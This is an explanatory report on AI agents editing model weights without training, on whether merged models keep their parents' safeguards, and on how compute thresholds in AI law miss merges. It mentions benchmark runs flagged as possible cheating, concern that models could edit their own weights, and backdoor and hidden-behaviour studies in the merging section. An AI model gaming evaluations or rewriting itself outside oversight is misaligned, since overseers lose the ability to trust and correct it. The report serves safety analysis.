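Takehi and colleagues also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Editing raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best, a gain of four or five questions in 500. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra didn't come from one local fault that an edit could remove. Qwen also scored below 8% before editing, but unlike Gemma, it had abilities that a fault was hiding.

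The size of the gain also depends on the settings used to run the model. A program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The critic Curtis Pyke says the Qwen gain shrinks sharply under other settings. Anyone running the model can change these settings for free, without editing its weights.

### Repeating the repair

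In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same task and let it run 10, 25 or 50 batches of 64 practice problems. The MATH-500 score rose from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 batches, 55.2% with 25 and 58.1% with 50. With Gemma 3 270M, no edit helped (the score fell by 0.8 points, which is within chance variation).

Opus instead repaired the model by changing its output, and left the internal loop direction alone. It rescaled the last normalisation step, which has the same effect as raising the temperature, and adjusted the scores of two tokens, "Wait" and the marker that ends the reasoning. If two possible next tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the model picks the first with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Rescaling that halves the scores lowers this to 73%, so the model more often picks something else and leaves the loop.

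When Kundu tested the rescaling alone, it raised the MATH-500 score to about 21% or 22%, roughly a third of the repair's total gain, and produced nearly all of the improvement on IFEval. A user could therefore get a large part of this repair by changing a setting.

Hu, Tang and colleagues blocked that route in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) by letting Astra edit the layers but not the final normalisation or the output table. They ran 16 searches of up to 50 requests each, on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows scores in per cent on questions that Astra didn't use. An asterisk means that Astra discarded the edit and kept the original weights.

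| Test | 0.8B original | 0.8B edited | 9B original | 9B edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.35 | 37.80 | 97.70 | 97.35* |
| IFEval | 21.40 | 58.12 | 89.30 | 91.14 |
| SciBench (university science problems) | 1.38 | 18.49 | 72.46 | 75.49 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 25.25 | 29.67 | 80.05 | 81.06* |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 34.17 | 35.07* | 82.89 | 82.15* |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 10.57 | 10.81* | 34.57 | 33.46* |
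| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.54 | 3.08 |

Edits to the small model worked only on tests where it had scored far below its ability. On MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the two tests that depend most on knowledge, Astra found no edits worth keeping for either model. The larger model had little to repair, and its biggest gain was three points.

The maths edit raised the small model's SciBench score by 20.1 points, more than the 17.1 points from an edit that Astra made specifically for SciBench. Hu, Tang and colleagues present this as generalisation across tasks. A simpler possible explanation is that one fault, the failure to finish, was lowering the model's scores on several tests.

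Three separate searches on the small model's maths had very different results. All three edited the last feed-forward table of layer 23.

| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 1,023 | 29.45 |
| First rerun | 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| Second rerun | 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

The best edit changed the output of a single hidden unit. Astra's edit in the MIT experiment was in layers 15 and 19, and Opus worked at the output, so there are evidently many ways to stop the repetition. Stopping it doesn't prove that the agent found its cause.

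Scores during the search were a poor guide to the final result. The small model's best score on its SciCode practice problems was 39 points above the original's, but it still solved none of the test problems. The larger model gained 30 points on practice maths and lost a third of a point on MATH-500. Some of the practice questions were different in kind from the test questions, and picking the best-scoring edits probably inflated the practice scores too. Astra did keep the original weights in six of the 16 searches, including the larger model's maths search.

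### Repairing and writing game controllers

Agents have repaired small control networks more reliably than they have repaired language models. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a network of 171,664 weights that steered a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. In a single reply, Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, about 6,000 numbers, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. According to Kundu, the edit added a separate path through a few units in each layer. This path controls the car until it clears the ramp, then switches off, and the trained network takes over.

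Kundu repeated the experiment with Opus on two failing networks. One controlled a car in a valley whose engine was too weak to climb the hill directly, so it had to swing back and forth to build up speed. The original network always pushed right and never reached the flag. After editing, it reached the flag in at least 99.9% of 1,024 runs, in all five attempts. The main part of every edit was a unit that calculates

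tanh(1000·v)

where v is the car's speed, positive to the right. The function gives nearly +1 for any noticeable movement to the right and nearly −1 for movement to the left, so it works as a switch that makes the car push in the direction it is already moving.

The second network hovered a lunar lander above its landing site and never landed it. With Opus's best edit, the lander came down between the flags in 85.6% of runs, compared with 80.3% for the simulator's hand-written controller. Opus had rebuilt that controller from memory inside the network and disconnected most of what the network had learned. Kundu describes these edits as grafts rather than repairs, though correctly converting a program into weights without testing it still takes skill.

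Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, reached a similar conclusion about networks that agents write from scratch. In three days at the Alan Turing Institute, they had Astra write networks for a small version of Breakout. The networks scored 514, 550 and 307, in line with the 517 that the MIT team reported. New networks averaged 515 on two altered versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one with the board mirrored and one with it upside down, so Astra wasn't recalling a finished network.

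A network trained for 500 million steps scored only 25 in the MIT comparison. Goworek and colleagues suspect that this training was badly tuned, since another study got 679 from the same training method, though that study's set-up may have differed.

Astra's Breakout network was a compiled program that used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, many of them so large that the units worked as on/off switches. Two agents separately translated it back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Handwritten digits follow no simple rules, and Astra's networks recognised 50% of them on average. A basic method that compares each image with the average image of each digit recognised 82%, and a trained network of the same shape recognised 97%.

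### How much an agent can read in the weights

An agent has to work out what a model's weights do before it can edit them with understanding. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether Opus could do this by giving it the complete weights of small image classifiers as text, about 125,000 weights per classifier. Opus had no tools and could not run the classifiers.

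Opus was good at local arithmetic. For one network, it correctly worked out from stored statistics that training had stopped after about three steps. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the output weights fell into two groups, matching the dataset's vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Opus still found the groups but named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order, which was now wrong. It also misidentified networks trained on fast-food photos as CIFAR-10 networks, and described a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images as an animal classifier.

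Ahmed concludes that Opus combines simple calculations near the network's input and output with memories of well-known datasets, and that it doesn't trace the computation between input and output. The results come mostly from single runs on one model, and Ahmed didn't test editing.

Kundu's results are similar. When shown the middle layers of small language models trained on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, Opus answered "English" all 15 times. But its answers correctly included the attention head that copies earlier text in all 15 attempts, using a published method of analysis that the prompt never mentioned. Opus also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. Agents can analyse structures they know how to look for, but they tend to guess when asked what a network learned.

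Goworek and colleagues tried the same with Astra on games of their own design. Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole. In a harder test, they gave Astra two small language models as text, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a trigger word. Astra picked the tampered model in 10 of 10 runs when they had tampered with it throughout training. When they had tampered with it only through extra training at the end, Astra picked it in 7 of 10 runs, which could be luck. It never identified the trigger or the behaviour.

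The agent needed evaluation requests to repair the language models because it couldn't tell from their weights what they would do and had to run them. It didn't need evaluation requests to repair the game controllers, whose behavior it could work out from the weights. The game prompts also included the simulation's source code, so the agent knew what a good controller had to do.

### A benchmark for weight editing

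Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, collected 42 tasks to measure these abilities separately and limited how often agents could run the networks, so that they couldn't succeed by trial and error alone. The score for a task is

score = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

G is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, D is the drop on tests of other abilities, u is the size of the edit, and c is the share of the computing budget used. All four are between 0 and 1. A perfect repair that lowers results on the other tests by 10 points scores 0.80, or 0.65 if the agent also uses up its edit-size and computing budgets.

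The table shows average scores for the two best agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol.

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 10 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 13 | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 5 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks from nothing | 6 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing models without data | 8 | 0.207 | 0.220 |
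| Average of the five types | 42 | 0.535 | – |
| Average on the 38 tasks both attempted | 38 | 0.546 | 0.568 |

The agents did well at writing small control networks but badly at repairing language models. Marasini and colleagues report that no agent's repair of a language model came close to one fitted with gradients. GPT-6.1-sol skipped four tasks, all involving reasoning loops, the same kind of fault as Qwen's. Opus scored above zero on only three of those four.

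In the test of impossible edits, the agent must decide whether a weight change can restore an ability or whether the model never had it. Qwen and Gemma differed in this way in the MIT experiment. The Claude models did no better than guessing on the test.

The scores are lower bounds, because runs that the audit flagged as possible cheating count as zero and nobody had reviewed them yet. The audit flagged 11 of Opus's 77 runs. For about half the tasks, the researchers' own reference solution used access that the agents didn't have, such as gradients, so some of these tasks may be impossible under the rules. Astra, which made the original Qwen repair, was not among the agents tested.

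### Comparison with fine-tuning

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares agents' weight edits with fine-tuning on tasks with sixteen examples. Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The agents' edits mostly wrote into the weights the same internal signal that such examples produce, so the model did the task without examples in its prompt.

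The finished edits matched fine-tuning, and the most economical changed only a few thousand weights. On models with 7 billion weights they did better, with an average of 89.7% compared with 73.0% for a LoRA adapter. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* still concludes that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy", and several of its findings explain why:

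- The 89.7% covers only the six edits that the agents completed. If unfinished runs count as well, one of the agents falls below fine-tuning.
- The agents already knew a lot about the tasks. When they could use only the sixteen examples, just the strongest agent stayed close to fine-tuning. Given a description of the task and no answers, an agent could write its own and reach 93%, compared with 94% with the real ones.
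- The edited models handled reworded questions only if the agent had known the wordings in advance.
- The edits grew with the size of the model, and the large ones damaged it.

An agent's prior knowledge is a legitimate advantage if the goal is a working model, but a fair comparison would then let the same agent write extra training examples for fine-tuning. The main benefit of editing is that a person can see which weights hold the new skill.

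### What an edit costs

The MIT session took nearly 16 hours, excluding the outage. Kundu reports that the repeat with Opus cost $8.48 for six runs, including a failed pilot and a test call. If the other four were the three Qwen searches and the Gemma control, each cost about two dollars. The price covers only the use of Opus, not the separate data-centre card that produced Qwen's practice answers.

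The operation counts used earlier for merging allow a rough comparison with fine-tuning. Fifty batches of 64 problems require 3,200 answers. If these averaged 10,000 tokens, which is plausible for a model that often ran to 32,768, generating them would take about 5×10¹⁶ operations. The small fine-tune in the earlier comparison would take about 5×10¹⁵ on a model of this size, so the search uses roughly ten times as much arithmetic. This excludes the agent's own arithmetic, which is likely to be larger still because the agent is a far bigger model.

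The fine-tune should take a minute or two on a data-centre card and cost a few cents, while the agent's edit costs two dollars, which is more but still trivial. Goworek and colleagues suggest that running a frontier model as an agent might even cost more than training the small networks in these experiments from scratch.

The comparison is incomplete because nobody has reported how a fine-tune of that size changes Qwen3.5-0.8B's MATH-500 score. Training on examples of short, finished reasoning would probably reduce the looping, but this is a guess. Franzen also notes that the MIT team did not show that editing saves time or computing. Editing does take less preparation, since the user supplies practice questions with final answers instead of worked solutions.

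### Search or understanding?

The MIT post drew enthusiasm and objections within a day. Takehi predicted on X that language models would soon optimise weights by reasoning about them, and compared the method to debugging, in which a developer describes a failure and the agent finds the cause and patches it.

The main objection is that the agent finds edits by trying them, so, as Ahmed points out, an edit that raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding. Matthew Honnibal argues that the claim of "natively" reading weights covers very different set-ups, since only three of the eight MIT experiments used raw weights alone and every language-model experiment used Python. Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code can turn the first layer of a game network into a picture from which a person can guess the game.

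Fifty evaluations are far too few for blind search among 800 million weights. Sakana AI's evolutionary search took 1,000 trials to set six numbers. So Astra must have used knowledge of how language models work to reduce the problem to a few candidates. Much of the remaining work was ordinary testing. In Hu, Tang and colleagues' best maths run, 32 of the 50 requests generated answers to measure performance, and 18 examined the model's internal signals. The uneven results of the three maths searches suggest that luck in choosing where to look matters a great deal.

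Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, called the MIT work a cool paper. He thinks it shows that Astra is surprisingly good at this existing kind of research, rather than anything "spooky". His view fits the evidence, since the agents use known methods but apply them quickly and without supervision.

If the agent's contribution is mostly knowing which weights to edit, a fixed procedure might replace it. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) proposes one that uses only forward passes. Randomly changing all the weights gives a search very little information, because the noise in each trial grows with the number of weights. The procedure instead compares the model's internal signals on contrasting inputs, finds the few directions in which they differ, and edits only the weights that act on those directions. To fix looping, it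 could compare answers that finish with answers that don't. ThinkEdit, an existing method, does something similar to stop models from reasoning too briefly.

Other work designs or trains models to be easier for agents to edit. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), language models write the entries of a lookup table that serves as the whole model, which suits an agent better than millions of interacting weights. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) rehearses agents' edits during an image model's training to make the model easier to edit later, and measures the edits' side effects on new images.

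### Models that edit themselves

Critics worry most that AI agents might go from editing other models to editing themselves. Maxime Fournes, head of Pause AI, a group that wants to stop frontier AI development until developers can prove it safe, warned that successful weight editing could speed up dangerous progress. According to Franzen, such concerns arise because capable models could modify other models and eventually themselves.

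*Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* describes an early experiment in which a language model with 27 billion weights rewrote its own weights without gradients. An open-weight model can do this on any machine that runs it, whereas Astra would need access to files that OpenAI keeps private.

The MIT experiments didn't test repeated self-improvement, and the results give little reason to expect it soon. The gains came from repairing a fault in a very small model and shrank to three points or less at 9 billion weights. The method also took more computing than a small fine-tune. Goworek and colleagues think the cost of running the agent would undermine repeated self-improvement.

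Fournes is concerned about where the ability is heading, and it has improved quickly. In tests by Goworek and colleagues, Anthropic's best model of late 2025 gave the same answer for 19 of 20 game networks, so it was mostly guessing. Its successor of July 2026 got 28 of 29 networks right but wrote weak ones, and Astra wrote strong ones in September. Goworek and colleagues suspect the improvement was an unintended result of further training on tasks such as programming. If so, developers may not notice the next improvement until someone outside tests for it.

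## Can tests of the parent models predict what a merged model will do?

Tests of the parent models predict a merged model's general ability fairly well, but they predict safeguards such as refusals poorly. On ability tests, a merged model usually scores between its parents' average and a few points above the better parent. Two parents that pass a safety test for different reasons can produce a merged model that fails it.

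Safety tests measure two separate things. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help with something harmful, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer, if it tried. A willingness test measures how often the model tries to help, rather than refusing, when someone asks. A model can pass an overall safety check by scoring low on either test.

### Three rules for guessing a score

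Someone who knows both parents' scores on a test could predict the merge's score in three ways:

- the ceiling rule: no higher than the better parent
- the average rule: about the average of the parents, weighted by their shares
- the surplus rule: above the better parent

The best data for comparing the rules come from *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025), although the study's purpose was to make chat models less overconfident. Instruction tuning had raised the models' average confidence on GPQA's science questions from about 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier merged base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions, increasing the instruction-tuned model's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

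They also ran two safety tests. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a higher score is worse. ToxiGen concerns hate speech, and a higher score is better. The table shows the scores, in per cent, for an equal merge of the two versions of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights.

| Test | Base | Instruct | Average of the two | Merge |
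|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 42.4 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 44.1 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 34.7 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 56.2 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| Big-Bench Hard (multi-step reasoning) | 54.3 | 63.3 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| MATH, hardest level | 16.3 | 55.8 | 36.1 | 43.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 19.4 | 77.1 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| ToxiGen (higher is safer) | 43.2 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 43.3 |

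No rule fits all seven rows. The merge beat both parents on the three knowledge tests, where the parents were about level. On reasoning and maths, where the instruct model was well ahead, the merge scored between the parents' average and the better parent's score. It matched the average on IFEval, and on ToxiGen it was no better than the worse parent.

The WMDP result matters most here because it concerns a dangerous capability. All nine Gemma merges scored above both parents, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Six of the nine merges of Qwen2.5, which has 7 billion weights, also did, by at most 1.7 points. WMDP has 3,668 questions, so 2.4 points is about 88 more right answers, which is probably more than chance would produce. The nine merges are closely related, so they don't count as nine separate confirmations. The gain is about the same size as the one on MMLU-Pro, so hazardous knowledge probably rose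 along with general knowledge.

Merged models beat their better parent only slightly on general knowledge. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier report gains of more than 4 points on MMLU-Pro for their larger models, but those gains are over the instruct version. For the 12-billion-weight model, the base version was the better parent, and the best merge beat it by 1.9 points. Going beyond the parents, with a coefficient of 2.0 on the instruction-tuning changes, lowered the IFEval score to 10.3% and the score on the hardest maths to 0.6%.

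With mixed public models, the average rule can predict too high or too low a score, depending on the merging method. Hitit and colleagues merged twelve models, and the merges scored 2.1 points above their parents' average with task arithmetic but 4.3 points below it with Iso-C. These experiments are a poor test of the ceiling rule because the parent treated as the "best" wasn't the strongest one.

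A merged model can score far above its best parent when a task needs two skills that different parents hold. Sakana AI's merged model, for example, scored 22 points higher than its best parent on Japanese maths problems. A dangerous task could also combine skills in this way, such as specialist knowledge from one model and programming ability from another. For a capability that the parents share, the better parent's score plus two or three points looks like a reasonable upper estimate for pairs like these, but for a task that combines their separate skills, the parents' scores may not give a useful upper limit.

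### Two parents that pass and a merge that fails

Suppose a tester sends each model a hundred harmful requests and counts the useful answers. The count depends on how often the model tries to answer and how often its attempts are useful. If the two are independent, the rate of useful answers is their product. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Attempts that are useful (%) | Requests it attempts (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
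|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A, knowledgeable and careful | 70 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Parent B, ignorant and willing | 10 | 90 | 9.0 |
| Merge, if both columns average | 40 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Merge with A's knowledge and B's willingness | 70 | 90 | 63.0 |

With a limit of 10%, both parents pass and both merges fail. In the third row, the merged model's knowledge and willingness are exactly the averages of its parents' values, yet it gives harmful answers twice as often as the worse parent. Averaging the parents' final scores would have predicted 5.2%.

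The reason is that the product of two averages differs from the average of two products. If c is the share of useful attempts and w the share of requests attempted, an equal merge of this kind exceeds the average of its parents by

−(c_A − c_B)(w_A − w_B)/4

Here the excess is −(0.6 × −0.88)/4, or 13.2 points. It is positive whenever the more capable parent is the less willing one, which is common because developers put the most effort into safeguards on their most capable models. A tester who reports only the final score leaves out the information needed to see this problem. Reporting capability and willingness separately allows a cautious estimate that multiplies the highest capability of any parent by the highest willingness of any parent, which gives the 63% in the last row.

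The risk is greatest when one parent is a specialist. A parent fine-tuned on a subject such as advanced biology has knowledge that the other parent lacks, and its developer may have relied on refusals to prevent misuse of that knowledge. If both parents have only the knowledge in their shared base model, the merged model can provide little that a version of that base with weaker safeguards couldn't.

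Nobody seems to have measured this case directly for a dangerous capability. The Gemma merges are the closest evidence. A merge of 90% instruct and 10% base weights kept 98% of the improvement in following instructions that tuning had brought, but only about a third of the improvement on ToxiGen. It scored 58.2 on ToxiGen, compared with 86.4 for the instruct model and the 82.1 that the average rule predicts.

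ToxiGen may not measure willingness, however. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier describe it as measuring the toxic text a model generates, but the public toolkit they used normally has the model judge whether a given statement is hateful and scores its yes-or-no answer. The Gemma base model and three of its merges all scored exactly 43.2, as one would expect if they gave the same answer to every question. If the test was run this way, the fall in score shows that a small share of base weights can impair a model's judgement of hate speech, but it doesn't show whether the model's refusals changed.

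The change was also abrupt. ToxiGen scores for the Gemma merges stayed at about 43 up to an equal mix, rose to 58 by a share of 0.8, and jumped 28 points between 0.9 and 1. TNG's merges of DeepSeek models showed a similarly sudden switch in reasoning behaviour near an equal mix. In the larger Gemma models, accuracy on knowledge tests varied smoothly with the share, so a few test runs are enough to estimate the rest of the curve. Estimating behaviour this way is unsafe because it can change suddenly between the tested shares.

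### Is the least safe parent a floor?

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that the public base model is a "safety floor", because anyone can already download it and a merge with its safer version must be at least as safe. This is the reverse of the ceiling rule, and their results don't fully support it. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the Qwen base model on ToxiGen, though gaps that small may be chance. The Gemma merges also count against the claim, because they scored slightly higher than their base model on WMDP, which tests knowledge of hazardous subjects.

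A base model is also harder to misuse than its safety scores suggest, because it follows fewer instructions. The Gemma base followed 19% of the instructions in IFEval, and the merge with 90% instruct weights followed 76%. A merge with a base model's safeguards and a chat model's helpfulness would be more dangerous than the base, even if it scored the same on every safety test. The paper strongly cautions anyone using such merges to run thorough safety tests first.

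### What merging has done to safeguards

In 2024 Hasan Hammoud and colleagues tested several popular merging methods in a paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". They found that the methods passed on poor safety training along with the intended specialist skills. To address this, they generated artificial safety questions and specialist questions, then used both in merging methods that set their coefficients from data. This tuned the merge to preserve refusals of harmful requests as well as specialist skills, and the resulting models did well on both.

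That result concerns merges with at least one badly aligned parent. Merges seem to be safer when all the parents refuse harmful requests. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every pair of five specialised models derived from aligned ones, ten merges in all. Given the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, with no attempt to trick them, the merges almost never complied. This supports the average rule in its easiest case, since the average of two scores near zero is near zero. The paper gives the mean over all ten merges, which could hide a single worse one, though it could not be much worse because the mean is near zero.

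Tests that use plain requests and a yes-or-no verdict may also miss smaller changes. *AlignMerge* (2025) compares merged models with a parent trained for safety, using harmful requests and requests that could have good or bad purposes. Ordinary merging had a "small but important set of failure modes". Many of the doubtful answers scored below a toxicity classifier's threshold, but the model's internal signals had moved away from those of the safe parent. The paper's proposed method limits this movement during merging and avoids copying the safe parent's worst fault, which was refusing any discussion of subjects such as protest.

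Even if each parent model passes a safety test on its own, the merged model may not be safe. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that hidden behaviour in a parent can survive merging and appear only in the merged model.

Merging can also repair safeguards. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) mixes the weight changes from specialist training with those from safety training. This made Llama 3 models for medicine and finance much safer, with little or no loss of specialist skill. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges a fine-tuned model with its version from before fine-tuning. This reduced the loss of safety without extra safety data and improved performance on the new task. Like the safety vectors described among the direct weight edits, both methods deliberately add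 a parent known to be safe.

In these results, the least safe parent gives the best warning of an unsafe merge. If every parent refuses harmful requests and none has been tampered with, the merged model probably refuses them too. If one parent doesn't refuse them, the other parents' scores are of little use for predicting what the merged model will do.

### Predicting which merges will work

Some researchers look for measurements of the parent models that would predict a merged model's quality before anyone builds it. They call a model's tendency to merge well its mergeability. *Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) scores an adapter's mergeability by merging it with many random sets of other adapters and taking the fraction of merges in which its skill survives. An adapter whose skill survives nine merges in ten scores 0.9.

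The main experiment taught single facts to the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. The model already gave correct answers to 1,107 of 1,931 questions about people, places and other things. For each of the other 824, the researchers trained an adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page. They then merged the 639 adapters that corrected the model's answer.

The best predictor of whether a fact survived merging was how close the base model's probability for the right answer had been to that for its preferred wrong answer. The size of the adapter's weight changes barely predicted survival, with a rank correlation of 0.10 (1 would be a perfect match in order and 0 none). In a second experiment, on 81 language tasks for Mistral-7B, merging also reduced performance less on tasks the base model was already fairly good at.

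If this holds for dangerous knowledge, a capability that the base model almost has would be more likely to survive a merge than one that fine-tuning added from scratch. Rahamim and colleagues didn't test that, and a fact learned from one Wikipedia page is much simpler than the skills that worry safety testers.

They conclude that mergeability depends mainly on the individual model, not on the group it joins. In their test, adapters with a perfect score kept their facts whichever adapters they were merged with. But an adapter gets a perfect score by keeping its facts in every sampled merge, so these adapters were already likely to keep them in new merges. Adapters with middling scores would have been a harder test.

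Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, disagree. They fine-tuned CLIP image models on 20 tasks, merged all 190 pairs with each of five methods, and scored a merge of models A and B by

½ × (merge's accuracy on A's task / A's accuracy + merge's accuracy on B's task / B's accuracy)

They then took 28 measurements on each pair, such as the angle between the task vectors, and fitted a weighted sum of them for each merging method to predict the merge results. To test these predictions, they left out every pair involving one task, fitted the weights on the rest, and predicted the results for the pairs they had left out.

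The correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the method. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r picks the better of two merges with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 65% for 0.45 and 75% for 0.70, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The predictor would help someone narrow down a long list of candidates, but it can't guarantee that any one of them is good. It was trained only to rank merges, so its output has no fixed relation to the accuracy a merge will reach.

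Which measurements were useful also depended on the merging method. On average, two methods shared 64% of their five most important measurements, and some measurements that predicted a good merge under one method predicted a bad one under another. The most consistent predictor was gradient alignment, which is whether reducing errors on example data would move the two models' weights in similar directions. Measuring it requires ten examples per task and some backward passes, so the parents' files alone are not enough.

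The two studies partly address different questions. Rahamim and colleagues test whether one parent's skill survives merging, and they average over random partners, which hides any effect a particular partner has. Zhou and colleagues test how well a pair does together. The first study used language models and mostly one merging method, while the second used image models and five methods. It remains open how much mergeability depends on the individual model.

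Parents' test scores also don't show how long they trained, and longer fine-tuning can make a model merge less well. Li, Tang and colleagues note that people who publish fine-tuned models often don't disclose such settings, so two parents with the same benchmark score could merge very differently.

### How many merges there are to test

If tests of the parents can't predict how a merged model will behave, the alternative is to test the merges themselves. A pool of twelve fine-tuned models has 4,083 possible groups of two or more (2¹² = 4,096 subsets, minus the empty one and the twelve single models). Hitit and colleagues tried 76 per base model, or 1.9%.

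This is before anyone chooses a method or coefficients. Allowing each included parent one of five coefficients gives

6¹² − 1 − 12 × 5 = 2,176,782,275

recipes for a single merging method, because each parent has six options (left out, or one of the five values). By the earlier estimate of 62 days for testing 1,000 merges on one consumer graphics card, with a thousand questions each, the 4,083 groups would take 253 days and the two billion recipes about 370,000 years. A laboratory with a thousand such cards could finish the groups in six hours, but would still need 370 years for the recipes. And Hugging Face has far more than twelve fine-tuned versions of any popular base model. With a hundred, the number of groups is about 10³⁰.

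The dispute over mergeability affects how much testing could be saved. If each model has a fixed tendency to merge well or badly, twelve measurements would cover all twelve models in the pool. If results depend on pairs, there are 66 pairs to test for each method. If they depend on the whole group, each merge has to be tested directly. Even in the best case, the developer of one parent can't run these tests before release, because some of the other parents won't exist yet.

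Testing a random sample of merges gives limited assurance. If 300 randomly chosen merges all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such merges would fail. In a pool with 4,083 groups, about 40 could still fail. The 1% limit also applies to the merges people use only if they pick them at random. Someone running an evolutionary search for a harmful skill would be looking for the ones that fail.

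### What the studies measured

Of these researchers, only Hu, Minixhofer and Collier appear to have tested merges for hazardous knowledge. They used multiple-choice questions on models with 7 and 12 billion weights, and picking the right answer from four is very different from carrying out a harmful task. Hammoud and colleagues, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, *AlignMerge* and the two papers on repairing safeguards tested safety behaviour. The large comparisons that provide most of the evidence on how merging works, including Google's PaLM-2 experiments and those of Hitit and colleagues, used only general tests.

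With little extra work, Hitit and colleagues could also have tested how merging affects a model's refusal of harmful requests. Five of the 48 public models they merged had been modified to stop refusing, and each pool contained at least one of these. The pool for the smallest Llama model also contained one trained for safety. All their twelve-parent merges therefore mixed models that refuse with models that don't, but none of the sixteen benchmarks tests how a merged model responds to harmful requests.

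To settle the question, a study would need parents in all four combinations of high and low capability with strong and weak refusals. It would measure capability and willingness separately in each parent and record what each rule predicts before building the merges. It would test several merging methods and closely spaced mixing shares, especially near the ends of the range, where the ToxiGen scores jumped. The capability tests should require the model to carry out tasks, including some that need skills from both parents.

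A first version could avoid dangerous material. Researchers could invent a set of facts, teach them to one parent with an instruction never to reveal them, and fine-tune a second parent, which never sees the facts, to answer every question. The share of merged models that reveal the facts would measure how often merging with a model that has weaker safeguards exposes knowledge the first parent was told to withhold.

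## Do safety tests and laws cover changes made without training?

Safety tests and laws mostly don't cover changes made without training. The EU, California and New York all rely heavily on compute to decide which modified models their AI laws cover, and a merge uses almost none. Developers' tests before release can cover more. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible, which probably tested it harder than most merges would.

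### Why laws count compute

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops a model that can do a wide range of tasks and puts it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. But the Act doesn't specify when someone who changes another company's model becomes the provider of the result.

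The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap mainly by counting compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training examples, so a single figure reflects both. Developers can estimate it fairly easily, and they can do so before training starts because they have to reserve the machines. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but it considers it infeasible to list every task that a general-purpose model must be able to do, and it wants conditions that are simple to check because so many companies have to check them.

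The Commission set its threshold for modifications relative to the original model's training compute because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently. This assumes that people modify models by training them on more data. A merge uses no new data, and the compute it takes is unrelated to how much earlier training it brings in.

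### The one-third criterion applied to a merge

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if "the training compute used for the modification is greater than a third" of the original model's. By the rule of thumb used earlier for costs, training a model with 7 billion weights on ten trillion tokens takes about 4×10²³ operations, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.4×10²³. The table compares this threshold with different ways of counting the compute behind a merge.

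| What counts as the modification | Operations | How many times too small |
|---|---|---|
| One merge by task arithmetic | 5×10¹⁰ | 3 trillion |
| Twelve small fine-tunes behind the parents | 5×10¹⁷ | 300,000 |
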